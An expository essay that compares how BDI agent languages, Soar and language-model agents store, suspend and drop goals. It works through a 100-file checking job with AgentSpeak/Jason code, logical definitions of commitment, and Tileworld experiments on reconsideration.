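# How agents keep their goals: intention and goal stacks in BDI and Soar compared with the text memories of language agents

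## Two ways of building an agent that keeps a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a warehouse floor, a flight simulator or a folder of documents, to get something done. The program runs in a loop. It observes (reads a sensor, a message or the result of its last action), decides what to do next, does it, and starts again. Most jobs worth giving an agent take many turns of this loop, so the agent has to keep track of the job from one turn to the next. Otherwise, it can only react to its latest observation.

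Programmers have found two broad ways to make an agent keep a goal. In the older one, the goal is a data structure inside the program, and fixed rules create, keep and remove it. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs work this way, and so does Soar, a system that dates from the early 1980s. In the newer one, used by programs called language agents, the goal is a piece of text. On every turn, a language model reads that text along with a record of what has happened so far, and writes the next action.

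Soar discards subgoals readily, and many language agents now keep written task lists that anyone can open. This gives reason to doubt that older agents hold their goals firmly, or that language agents keep theirs where no one can inspect them.

### Goals, plans and stacks

A goal is a state of affairs or a task that an agent's behaviour aims to bring about, and a plan is a way of achieving it. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* similarly divide practical reasoning into deliberation, which settles what state of affairs to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which settles how to achieve it.

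The two designs differ in how they handle a failed plan. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues' write-up of a panel discussion from the late 1990s, gives the example of a traveller who misses a train. She can still reach her destination because she knows where she is and remembers where she wanted to go. A subroutine in conventional software has no record of why it is running, so it cannot recover from a failure unless a programmer wrote code for that particular recovery. For Georgeff and colleagues, this record of the goal may be just the value of a variable, provided that it represents the desired end state.

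Plans usually leave many details open. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes someone who plans to feed a family of four for a weekend, with pasta on Saturday and a salad on Sunday. The plan includes buying cheese but leaves the exact amount open. It requires shopping before cooking but does not fix the order in which items go into the cart. Each step also creates subgoals. To cook the pasta, the person needs the ingredients, and to get the ingredients, they need to go to the shop.

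A stack is a simple way to store such a chain. It is a list that a program adds to and removes from only at one end, the top. On a goal stack, each subgoal sits on the goal it serves. The program works on the top goal, removes it when it is done, and returns to the goal underneath. STRIPS, an early planning program, worked this way. If the top goal was already true, STRIPS removed it. If not, it looked for an action that would make the goal true, replaced the goal with that action, and put the action's preconditions on top. The top of the stack shows what the program is doing now, and the entries below it show why.

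### Soar and its rules

*SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) traces the system back to the Logic Theorist of 1956, one of the first AI programs, and its successor, the General Problem Solver. Soar first ran in 1982. Its founding idea is that every attempt to reach a goal is a search from a current state to a desired one, using operators that turn one state into another. The paper's standard example is the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one gap. The states are the arrangements of the tiles, the operators are the slides, and the goal is one particular arrangement.

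Soar stores its knowledge of how to act as if-then rules, called production rules. A rule fires when its if-part matches the contents of working memory, which holds what the agent perceives, what it has worked out so far, and what it is trying to do. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when no obstacle blocks its path. All matching rules fire at once, each contributing a proposal or a preference, and a fixed procedure then picks the operator.

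When an obstacle comes within range of the robot, the rule no longer matches and Soar withdraws the proposal. Much of working memory likewise lasts only as long as the reasons for it. Other contents, such as a robot's running count of the objects in a room, stay until an operator changes them. How long a goal survives depends heavily on which of these two groups it belongs to.

The goal stack is also in working memory. Soar adds a level to the stack at an impasse, when its rules are not enough to choose or carry out an operator. In the 1987 design, each level held one goal and the problem space, state and operator in use for it. Rules could add to working memory, but only the fixed decision procedure could change the stack. A separate component deleted whatever had become irrelevant.

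Early Soar was barely an agent in the sense of the loop above. Newell and colleagues listed interaction with an outside environment among its missing parts. They had tested it on puzzles and on a partial copy of R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. The current version has the whole loop, from an input phase to an output phase, and Laird reports that Soar agents have been used in robots, computer games and large simulations.

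### From a theory of intention to BDI

The BDI tradition started in philosophy. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans that feed into a person's further reasoning. He argued that people form intentions because an intention settles a matter and so narrows what is left to think about. This is useful for a computer program with limited time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into an outline for an artificial agent, which later writers call IRMA. IRMA has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, plus a library of plans the agent can carry out.

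According to *Planning Agents*, the first BDI architecture to be implemented was the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which came from a neighbouring project and which Georgeff and Lansky described in 1987. Its best-known application was fault diagnosis for the space shuttle. Martha Pollack, who had worked on IRMA, points out in the panel paper that PRS does not require designers to follow Bratman's theory. The designer of each application decides how beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another. BDI is therefore best understood as a family of architectures that keep these three in separate stores, and in particular have a place for intentions. An intention is a goal together with the plan the agent has adopted for it, and the agent keeps it until some rule removes it. Research on what that rule should be began with Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*, which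 sets out in logic the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal.

Soar and BDI developed separately, Soar from psychology and from building systems to see how they behaved, and BDI from philosophy and logic. They are nonetheless closely related. Milind Tambe, the Soar researcher among Georgeff and colleagues, maps a BDI agent's intentions to the operators Soar has selected, its beliefs to part of Soar's current state, and its rules for dropping an intention to the conditions under which a Soar operator terminates. He acknowledges that this mapping leaves out much of Soar, but it is enough to justify treating the two as versions of one approach. Engineers had also used both to simulate air combat.

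### Language agents

The third tradition is much younger, dating from about 2022. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given. Its knowledge lies in the numerical weights set by training. By itself, it only produces text. To turn it into an agent, programmers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, reads its output, carries out the action specified in the output (such as running a search or opening a file), and adds the result to the record for the next turn.

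*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a language agent as a general-purpose model surrounded by modules for memory, planning and tools. All the text the model receives at one step, called its context, serves as short-term memory. ReAct, one of the earliest of these systems, relied on this memory. Because the context has limited space, other designs store text outside it and put selected pieces back when they seem useful. Reflexion, for example, keeps a repository of past experiences.

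Older knowledge-based systems had an operation for telling them things, which wrote a new fact into a store where it stayed. Language models have no such operation, as Bădică and colleagues point out. If a user tells a model that Costin Bădică is the new head of Google, the model will answer accordingly only while that sentence is in its context, and the next user will get the old answer. Retraining can change the weights, but it is too slow and expensive for assigning a short task. Goals given to a language agent have the same limitation. An instruction to check some files affects the model on a given turn only if the instruction, or something derived from it, is in the text that the scaffold supplies on that turn.

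### A hundred files

One small job is enough to compare these designs. An agent has to check 100 files in order. While it is checking file 37, an urgent message arrives that it has to deal with first. After it finishes file 60, it learns that the owner has cancelled the job. A good agent returns to file 37 after dealing with the message, and stops after file 60.

Resuming a job after an interruption is not difficult on its own, and neither is stopping when told to. An agent that never gave up a goal would return to file 37, but it would then process all 100 files. An agent that simply did whatever the latest message asked would stop at 60, except that it would already have abandoned the job at file 37. Doing both is harder because both messages interrupt the work, but the first only suspends the job while the second ends it.

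At file 37, the agent also has to remember two separate things, its goal (all 100 files checked) and its place. If it remembers only the goal, it may start again from file 1, or guess and skip file 37, which it had opened but not finished. Without the goal, it wouldn't know what to do with the file number.

If the agent drops the job when it is interrupted, 64 files go unchecked. This is worse if the agent reports that it has finished, because then nobody goes back to look. If the agent carries on after the job is cancelled, it makes up to 40 needless checks. How much harm they do depends on why the owner cancelled the job. They may only waste computing time, but if checking a file includes correcting it, and a colleague has begun to rewrite the whole set, an agent still working on file 61 is spoiling the colleague's work.

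Georgeff describes the same dilemma more generally in the panel paper. On his reading, an agent that follows classical decision theory replans whenever the world changes, while conventional software carries on regardless. He cites an experiment with a simulated robot that collected points on a grid while the points changed value, appeared and vanished. A cautious version replanned at every change, while a bold version committed to a plan and replanned only at crucial moments. Georgeff takes the results to favour commitment with occasional reconsideration. He adds that a program which never reconsidered would do better than the constant replanner in a slow world and rapidly fall behind it in a fast one, though his graph does not plot that case. The experiment suggests that how firmly an agent should stick to its plan depends on how fast things change, but results from one grid world do not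 show where the crucial moments fall in a different job.

Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention, which means reopening the question, from revising it, which means reaching a different answer and adjusting the rest of the plan. Someone with tickets for a musical in New York may hear that a favourite artist is playing nearer home, think it over, and go to New York anyway, reconsidering the trip without revising the plan. In the file job, the urgent message at file 37 is a reason to reconsider what to do next, but not to revise the goal of checking the files.

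### What to ask of each design

An agent's goal may be stored as an entry among a BDI program's intentions, an element in Soar's working memory, a sentence in a language agent's context or a line in a file on disk. The location determines what an interruption can push out or overwrite. A stored goal has authority when code acts on it regardless of what the language model writes. Even a well-organized to-do file lacks that authority if the model may or may not consult it.

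A rule may remove a goal because the agent has achieved it, or the goal may disappear along with a larger one that it served. In a language agent, the scaffold may cut the old text that states the goal to save space, or the text may stay while the model begins to write about something else. In the file job, the agent should still have the goal at file 37 and should drop it at file 60 because of the cancellation.

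An owner who wants to know, at file 50, whether the agent is still going to finish needs a record they can read, and that record has to match whatever is driving the agent. Bădică and colleagues call the older knowledge-based systems a "Glass Box", because their developers can trace the reasoning step by step, and a language model a "Black Box". Those labels describe how each system gets from what it knows to an answer. Reading a goal is a narrower task, and how easy it is depends on the reader. In the eight-puzzle example of Newell and colleagues, the top goal appears in working memory as the symbol G1, with pointers to a problem space P1, a state S1 and a desired state D1. A Soar programmer can follow those pointers to the exact target arrangement of tiles. The owner of the hundred files probably could not, but would easily understand an instruction in plain English.

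## How BDI programs store and carry out intentions

PRS has five main parts, as Omicini's *AgentSpeak(L) & Jason* shows: a database of beliefs, a library of plans, a set of goals, a stack of intentions, and an interpreter that works on all of them. In 1996 Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language that keeps the key features of PRS but is simple enough to define in logic. Jason is an open-source interpreter, written in Java, for an extended version of AgentSpeak. Bordini and Hübner's *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* reports that around 2010 Jason had more than 500 downloads a month and was used in university courses in 15 countries.

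### From an event to an action

An AgentSpeak program consists of some starting beliefs and a list of plans. Each plan has a trigger, which is the kind of event it responds to; a context, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs; and a body, which is a sequence of actions and subgoals. An event is a change in the agent's beliefs or goals. The interpreter repeats this cycle:

```
repeat:
    read the sensors, update the beliefs, queue each change as an event
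    event      := choose one event from the queue
    relevant   := plans whose trigger matches the event
    applicable := relevant plans whose context is true right now
    plan       := choose one applicable plan
    if the event came from outside:     start a new intention with the plan
    if an existing intention posted it: push the plan onto that intention
    intention  := choose one intention
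    carry out one step of its top plan
    remove any plan or intention that has finished
```

*BDI Agent Architectures*, a survey by de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, found that the basic steps have stayed largely the same throughout the history of BDI research. Languages differ more in how they make choices, such as which intention to run next. By default, Jason runs one step of each intention in turn, while JAM runs the intention with the highest utility. In AgentSpeak, a programmer can replace the functions that choose the event, the plan and the intention.

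The interpreter checks for new input after each step, so an agent can take in a message while it is working through a file. The intention records how far the agent has got in the job.

In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge define an intention as a stack of partially instantiated plans, in which some variables already have values. It works like a goal stack, but its entries are plans, each with a record of its remaining steps. An agent can have many intentions at once, each a separate stack.

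Bordini and Hübner write an event as a pair ⟨*te*, *i*⟩, where *te* is the triggering event and *i* is the intention that posted it. For an event from outside, such as a message, *i* is empty. The interpreter uses *i* to determine whether a new plan belongs to an existing intention or starts a separate one.

### The file job in AgentSpeak

A program for checking the hundred files can be very short:

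```
+!check_files : true
   <- for ( .range(N, 1, 100) ) { !check(N) }.

+!check(N) : true
   <- open(N); inspect(N); close(N).

+urgent(M) : true
   <- !answer(M).

+!answer(M) : true
   <- draft(M); send(M).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context between the colon and the arrow, and the body after the arrow. The sign `+!` marks a new goal, `+` alone marks a new belief, and `!` inside a body posts a subgoal. A context of `true` places no condition on the plan. Names without a sign, such as `open(N)`, are actions.

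Suppose the agent has just opened file 37 when the urgent message arrives. Its only intention looks like this, with the top plan first:

```
file intention
   check(37)     still to do: inspect(37); close(37)
   check_files   still to do: files 38 to 100
```

The message adds the belief `urgent(m1)`, and this change becomes an event from outside. The interpreter therefore starts a second intention for it:

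```
message intention
   answer(m1)    still to do: draft(m1); send(m1)
   urgent(m1)    still to do: nothing
```

Answering the message doesn't change the file intention, so once the message intention is gone, the next step on the remaining stack is still `inspect(37)`. The agent doesn't have to work out from its history which file it was on, because the stack stores both the task and the agent's place in it.

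However, the program above does not deal with the message *first*. Jason gives each intention a turn, so the agent may inspect file 37, draft the answer, close file 37 and only then send the answer. If the order matters, the programmer has to say so:

```
+urgent(M) : true
   <- .suspend(check_files); !answer(M); .resume(check_files).
```

Jason's *suspend* command stops every intention aimed at the named goal, and *resume* lets them run again. With this change, the agent behaves as the owner would want at file 37.

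### Cancelling the job

After file 60, the owner's cancellation arrives and the agent adds `cancelled` to its beliefs. This addition is another event, but no plan has `+cancelled` as its trigger. Hübner and colleagues explain that an AgentSpeak interpreter treats an event with no relevant plan as insignificant and ignores it. The agent then continues through file 100, even though its belief base contains `cancelled`.

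This is how the language is meant to work. A goal such as `!check_files` is a call to a plan, and de Silva and colleagues note that in general no change in an agent's beliefs will make it drop a goal of this kind. The programmer has to connect the cancellation to the job, and one way is through the context of a plan:

```
+!check(N) : not cancelled
   <- open(N); inspect(N); close(N).
```

When the loop posts `!check(61)`, this plan is relevant but no longer applicable. The subgoal fails, and since the program has no plan to handle the failure, Jason discards the whole intention and the agent stops after file 60. The interpreter checks the context only when it chooses a plan, so a cancellation in the middle of a file would not take effect until the next file.

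The other way is an explicit command:

```
+cancelled : true <- .drop_intention(check_files).
```

Jason's *drop_intention* command removes every intention for the named goal, including suspended ones, so it would also work if the owner cancelled while the agent was busy with the message. It produces no event, so it triggers no other plan, and any file the agent had open would stay open. Jason's *fail_goal* command aborts the goal as though its plan had failed. This produces an event, so the programmer can add a plan that closes the file.

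A goal can also be in the event queue before it becomes an intention. According to lecture notes from the University of Liverpool, `drop_intention` removes a goal from the intentions, and `drop_desire` removes it from the event queue as well. A programmer who uses `drop_intention` may therefore leave a request for the same goal in the queue.

### Goals to do and goals to be

De Silva and colleagues call goals like `!check_files` procedural, or "goals to do". A declarative goal, or "goal to be", describes a state of the world or of the agent, and the agent can test whether that state holds. PRS, JACK, Jadex and Jason treat goals as procedural, while GOAL, 2APL and later versions of 3APL treat them as declarative.

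`!check_files` succeeds when its plan reaches the last step. The program doesn't describe the state in which all 100 files have been checked, so the agent can't test whether that state holds. If `inspect(52)` returned normally after reading an empty file, the agent would still finish the loop and count the goal as achieved.

The intention stack records which call led to which. This is more than an ordinary program offers when the interpreter can also look up other plans for the same call. But Georgeff and colleagues required a stored goal to represent the desired end state, and a procedural goal has only a name. A person can guess what the programmer meant by a name like `check_files`, but the interpreter can't.

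Hübner and colleagues repair this without changing the language. Their simplest example is a robot that has to get to a location. Its original plan sends it there with the action `go(X,Y)`, provided the battery is more than 20% charged. They add the test `?l(X,Y)` at the end, which fails unless the robot believes it is at that location. The general pattern, with Jason's present command names, is:

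```
+!g : g    <- true.
+!g : c    <- p; ?g.
+g  : true <- .succeed_goal(g).
```

Here `g` describes the goal, `c` is the original context and `p` is the original sequence of steps. If `g` is already true, the agent has nothing to do. Otherwise, it carries out `p` and then tests `g`. If `g` becomes true while `p` is under way, for whatever reason, the last line ends the attempt early.

For the file job, `g` could be the condition that the belief base holds a record `checked(N)` for every number from 1 to 100. This test would catch a file the loop skipped, but it would miss the empty file 52 if the plan wrote `checked(N)` after every inspection regardless of the result, because it compares the goal with the agent's beliefs rather than with the files themselves.

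Programmers name the pattern instead of writing it out each time, and a pre-processor turns it into ordinary AgentSpeak plans before the agent runs. Hübner and colleagues see this as an advantage over languages that need new syntax or a separate store of goals. But it also spreads the description of the goal over several plans in the running program.

Other BDI languages put the description into the goal itself. CAN has the construct Goal(φₛ, *P*, φ_f), where φₛ is the success condition, *P* is the program to run and φ_f is the failure condition. As Sardina and Padgham explain in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, the goal succeeds if φₛ becomes true while *P* is running, and fails if φ_f becomes true. If *P* ends and φₛ is still false, the agent runs *P* again. The file job would then have the form Goal(all_checked, !check_files, cancelled), and the cancellation would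 be part of the goal from the start. But the goal doesn't record how far *P* got, so if one file is missing its record at the end, the agent starts again from file 1 unless the programmer has told it to skip the files already checked.

Hübner and colleagues also have patterns for several commitment strategies, which are rules for when an agent may drop an intention. One pattern ties a goal to the reason for having it. In their example, a robot is going to the fridge because its owner wants a beer, and it drops the goal if it no longer believes the owner wants one. The same pattern would cover the cancelled files, with the owner's request as the reason.

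But the pattern ends the goal *with success*, so any plan that was waiting for the goal continues to its next step as though the goal had been achieved. If a larger plan is "check the files, then report that all files are checked", the agent would stop at file 60 and then send the report. The programmer could end the goal with failure instead, but would then have to handle that failure in the larger plan.

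### Suspended, active and dropped goals

A Jason programmer can move a goal between several states with `suspend`, `resume` and the drop commands, but has to decide in each program when to do so. Later research on BDI agents makes these states part of the language. In the resulting life cycle, a goal may be pending (the agent has it but has not started on it), active or suspended, and the agent can drop it from any of these states. Some versions add a waiting state for goals to keep something true. For example, a robot's goal of keeping its battery charged can wait until the charge gets low.

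This separates having a goal from working on it, a distinction that a program can otherwise only imitate. Hübner and colleagues program a museum robot that patrols at night and cleans by day. The patrol plan applies only when the battery is charged, so while the battery is charging, the robot keeps its goal of patrolling and the interpreter repeatedly fails to find an applicable plan. For cleaning, they use `suspend`, which is more efficient because the interpreter does not process suspended goals. When the robot sees several pieces of waste, another pattern makes it clean up one at a time and store the rest as beliefs, which imitates the pending state.

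The listing for the cleaning robot also appears to contain a mistake. As printed, the robot suspends cleaning when its battery becomes charged and resumes when the battery is no longer charged, which is the reverse of what the text describes. A Jason interpreter would follow the printed commands because it does not represent the purpose of suspending.

An explicit life cycle also lets the agent check a goal before resuming it. JAM does a simple form of this. It can suspend a goal to pursue a more important one, then recheck the suspended goal's context when the more important one is finished. If the context still holds, the agent continues from where it stopped. If not, it drops the goal. In the file job, a JAM agent could learn of the cancellation while answering the message and never return to file 37, provided the context mentioned cancellation.

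### Missing plans and failed steps

This all assumes the programmer has supplied a plan for whatever happens. A standard BDI agent can use only the plans in its library, although some newer systems have a language model write plans. Hübner and colleagues list three ways a plan can fail: the agent has no usable plan for a subgoal, a test is false, or an action does not work.

Rao's original AgentSpeak had little support for handling failure. Bordini and Hübner point out that, under the earlier rule, an agent discarded the whole intention when a subgoal had no applicable plan. Rao had included a symbol for deleting a goal, `-!`, but had not explained what it meant, and Jason's developers used it to handle failure. When a plan for `!check(37)` fails, Jason suspends the intention and posts the event `-!check(37)`. A plan triggered by that event can clean up, try again or do something else. If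 there is no such plan, Jason still discards the intention.

One unreadable file can therefore end the job. If `open(37)` fails and the program has no failure plan, the agent loses the entire loop. A single line prevents this:

```
-!check(N) : true <- log_problem(N).
```

The agent now records the problem and goes on to the next file. If the programmer had written `!check(N)` instead of `log_problem(N)`, the agent would keep trying to open file 37, possibly forever.

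The new line also undoes one of the earlier repairs. If the program relies on the context `not cancelled` to stop the job, `!check(61)` still fails after the cancellation, but the failure plan now catches the failure, logs a problem and lets the loop continue. The agent logs a problem for each of the remaining 40 files without checking any of them. The programmer has to notice this interaction, even though each line is reasonable on its own.

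Something similar can happen with the urgent message, whose plan suspends the file job, answers the message and then resumes the job. If the answer fails and no failure plan exists, Jason discards the message intention, including its last step, `.resume(check_files)`. The file intention stays in memory with its place intact and its goal still on the stack, but nothing will ever restart it.

In JACK, CAN and some other languages, agents recover from failed plans automatically. If one plan fails, the agent tries another for the same goal, and if none is left, it goes back to the goal above and looks for another way to achieve that. Sardina and Padgham show why it matters which goal the agent gives up, using the example of a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds it sold out. An AgentSpeak agent may drop the whole goal of quenching its thirst, and an agent in the earlier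 versions of CAN may wait indefinitely for a delivery. In their revised language, the agent gives up on soda and buys bottled water instead.

Automatic recovery cannot undo what the failed plan has already done, which is the main argument for leaving recovery to the programmer. An agent that has moved half the files in a folder before failing may need to move them back before trying anything else, and only someone who knows the job can say whether it should. Even so, Ricci, Bordini and colleagues (2018), in *AgentSpeak(ER)*, named failure handling among the things they wanted to improve in the language.

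### Intentions that conflict

Separate stacks preserve each intention's place in its plan, but not the conditions the plan depends on. If the urgent message tells the agent to move the whole folder to an archive, the agent will return to `inspect(37)` but be unable to carry it out because the file is no longer there.

*Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) examines an agent that has $1,700 to buy a laptop and a printer. The agent has chosen a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and the printer will cost between $300 and $500. An ordinary interpreter carries out both intentions step by step, so if the Sony costs $1,500, the agent buys it and may discover that it cannot pay for the printer only when it tries to buy one.

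The paper defines in logic which changes to the intentions are better. The agent should first prefer a set of intentions that can succeed in more of the situations it might face. Next, it should keep as many of its main goals as possible and change its plans as little as possible. If the agent can only delete intentions, it has to give up either the laptop or the printer. If it can also change how it pursues them, it can switch to a Lenovo for at most $1,000 and buy both.

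De Silva and colleagues describe methods for finding such conflicts in advance, for example by simulating different orders in which the agent could carry out its steps. These methods go beyond the basic cycle and need information that a plan library may not contain, such as the effects of each action. Shapiro and colleagues offer a standard for revising intentions but no implementation, and they do not specify when an agent should pause to revise them.

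## When BDI agents keep or drop an intention

Shapiro and colleagues left open when an agent should pause to revise its intentions. Philosophers and logicians have proposed conditions for dropping an intention, and experimenters have measured how often reconsidering is worthwhile.

### Why an agent should settle questions

Bratman's argument starts from the fact that real agents need time to think. The ideal agent of decision theory works out at every moment which action has the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Bratman and colleagues point out that the longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change and undermine the assumptions it started from.

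Intentions reduce how much an agent has to think. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting no longer needs to weigh everything she could do with her afternoon. She only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore any option that would make her miss the meeting and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that she will be there.

These savings disappear if she reopens the question every few minutes, so Bratman and colleagues want plans to be fairly stable. Because an agent cannot foresee the future, they also want plans to be partial, so that it doesn't waste effort on distant details, and the agent must sometimes be willing to give up a plan.

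The argument supports a general habit of leaving intentions alone, even though this will sometimes lead to a worse result than rethinking them. In a passage from his 1987 book, quoted by Cariani, Bratman judges the habit by its consequences. He considers it rational for an agent not to reconsider a particular intention if this follows from a habit that is reasonable to have. In a later article, Bratman restricts this way of judging habits for reflective people, but conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the design of artificial planners. A designer could then choose whichever habit gives the best results, and experiments can help to find it.

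### The filter and its override

IRMA, the design by Bratman and colleagues, uses a filter to protect existing plans. The filter checks whether each new option is compatible with what the agent already intends. The agent weighs compatible options against one another and, by default, discards incompatible ones.

The filter has to use much less computation than full deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues accept that it will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some incompatible options, and a "clogged" one blocks some compatible ones. A simple filter might check only whether two activities overlap in time or place.

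An override runs alongside the filter and contains the conditions under which the agent should consider an incompatible option. If a new option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the relevant part of its plan and weighs that part against the option. It may still decide to keep the plan.

In the file job, the agent can't answer a message and inspect file 37 at the same time, so the filter will discard the message unless the override covers urgent messages. Stopping after file 60 is also incompatible with a plan to check 100 files, so without a suitable override, the filter that screens out distractions would also discard the owner's cancellation.

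Bratman and colleagues distinguish five situations that can arise when an agent meets a new option. In the file job, they could look like this:

| Compatible with the plan? | Override? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The agent deliberates and changes its plan | The owner cancels the job and the agent stops |
| No | Yes | The agent deliberates and keeps its plan | An "urgent" message turns out to be able to wait |
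| No | No | The agent carries on, as it would have after deliberating | The agent ignores an advertisement |
| No | No | The agent carries on, but would have changed its plan after deliberating | The owner cancels from an address the override doesn't cover |
| Yes | Not needed | The agent considers the option as usual | The owner asks for a report once all the files are done |

With a more sensitive override, the agent would be less likely to miss a cancellation but would be interrupted more often by messages that can wait. Even an interruption that leads to a better plan takes time. Bratman and colleagues leave it to the designer to find the right sensitivity for the environment.

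No override can always judge correctly when an agent should reconsider an intention. Cariani points out that if an override could perfectly predict the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

### Conditions for dropping a goal

Cohen and Levesque approach the problem from a different direction. They define in logic the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal, without describing a mechanism that would check them. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent *x* has *p* as a persistent goal when three things hold:

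```
P-GOAL(x, p)  =  GOAL(x, LATER p)
              ∧  BEL(x, ¬p)
              ∧  BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),
                         ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

The agent wants *p* to become true later and believes that *p* is not true now. It gives up the goal only after it comes to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true (written □¬*p*, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not"). Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent "fanatically committed".

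For the file job, let *p* be the statement that the agent has checked all 100 files. The urgent message at file 37 gives the agent no reason to believe that *p* is true or impossible, so the goal persists while the agent answers the message. After file 100, the agent believes that *p* is true and can drop the goal. If someone had permanently deleted file 80 before the agent reached it, the agent could have concluded that *p* would never be true and given up. It could then have left the files after file 80 unchecked, even if the owner still wanted them checked.

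The cancellation after file 60 satisfies neither condition, because the agent hasn't checked the remaining 40 files but still could. A fanatically committed agent would therefore continue to file 100, even though nobody wants the job done.

The relativized form of the definition solves this by adding a reason, *q*, for having the goal:

```
P-R-GOAL(x, p, q)  =  GOAL(x, LATER p)
                   ∧  BEL(x, ¬p)
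                   ∧  BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q),
                              ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

If *q* is the statement that the owner wants the files checked, the agent may stop as soon as it learns of the cancellation. This works only if the designer has chosen the right reason. If *q* were the statement that the owner is responsible for the files, *q* would still be true after the cancellation and the agent would carry on.

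The reason for a goal can also be another goal. The goal of opening file 61 can depend on the goal of checking all the files, so the agent may drop the first once it has dropped the second. Cohen and Levesque also let one agent's intentions depend on what it believes another agent intends, which would suit a job that two agents share.

All these conditions depend on what the agent believes. An agent that hasn't yet read the cancellation still satisfies the definition if it continues, and one that wrongly believes it has checked every file may stop early.

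### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of an agent's beliefs and goals over time. Rao and Georgeff treat intentions as an attitude separate from beliefs and goals. They represent the future as a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. An outcome is *inevitable* if it occurs on every branch and *optional* if it occurs on at least one. In their theory, a goal is a desire that the agent has chosen, that is consistent with its other goals, and that it believes it can achieve.

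Keeping the three attitudes separate prevents some unwanted commitments. Someone may believe that having a tooth filled always hurts, and intend to have it filled, without intending to be in pain. Likewise, an agent that knows checking files uses computing time doesn't acquire the goal of using computing time, so it has no reason to keep a slower method if a faster one becomes available.

The separation also lets Rao and Georgeff define several commitment strategies, each of which sets how long an agent must keep an intention to bring about some outcome φ. In the formulas, ◇φ means that φ is true at some point in the future.

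| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until... | In symbols | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ is true | BEL(φ) | It continues |
| Single-minded | it believes φ is true, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | It continues |
| Open-minded | it believes φ is true, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It may stop if it has dropped the goal |

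Rao and Georgeff use "until" in a weak sense, which allows the condition never to come true. A blindly committed agent could therefore keep trying forever to check a file that no longer exists.

Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but they differ when the agent is unsure. Suppose file 80 is missing and the agent can't tell whether anyone will restore it. A single-minded agent may give up because it no longer believes it can finish, while an agent with a persistent goal has to keep it because it doesn't yet believe that finishing is impossible.

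Only an open-minded agent can respond to the cancellation, and only if the cancellation changes its goals. Its commitment strategy makes the intention depend on the goal but doesn't specify which events should remove the goal. Cohen and Levesque's *q* is more explicit because it ties the goal to a particular reason.

### What the programming languages leave out

The AgentSpeak interpreter doesn't implement any of these strategies. It continues a job after a cancellation unless the programmer has connected the two, so it drops intentions less readily than an open-minded agent does.

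An agent run by a BDI interpreter can give up sooner than a single-minded agent, because one unhandled failure ends the whole job. A file that fails to open may have been locked for only a few seconds, so the agent has no reason to believe the job is impossible. The interpreter checks only whether any plans are left, whereas the logical definitions depend on whether the goal can still come true.

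The success and failure conditions in CAN are closer to the theory, as are the commitment patterns that Hübner and colleagues wrote for AgentSpeak, but in both the programmer still has to supply the conditions for each goal. Most later BDI work has also left out IRMA's override. According to Cariani, much of the research outside the IRMA tradition stopped analysing reconsideration this way, and Wooldridge deliberately omits the override from his textbook account of BDI agents.

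The intention stack keeps an agent's place in a plan, but the program determines how readily the agent abandons that plan. An agent written in a BDI language may therefore have almost any degree of commitment.

### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated environment called the Tileworld to test agents' reasoning strategies. An agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear, so the best target may change while the agent is on its way to another one. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), they hypothesized that the best reasoning strategy would depend largely on the environment.

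Their agent used a simple version of IRMA's override. It reconsidered its current hole when a new one was worth at least a certain number of points more:

```
points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v
```

The agent ignores most new holes when *v* is high and considers all of them when *v* is minus infinity. A designer can make the same agent more or less committed by changing only *v*.

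Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simplified Tileworld and made reconsideration depend on time instead. As Cariani describes the experiment, a cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a middling agent after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold agent only after completing its current intention. The results matched the ranking Georgeff gave in the panel paper. Bold agents did better in slow worlds, where they saved time by reconsidering less often, and cautious agents did better in very fast ones.

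Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* gives more detailed figures for a similar comparison. The grid was 20 by 20, and an agent earned 10 points for each hole it reached. Each agent had 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. Schut and Wooldridge varied the world's rate of change, which they call dynamism, from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 time steps. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score possible.

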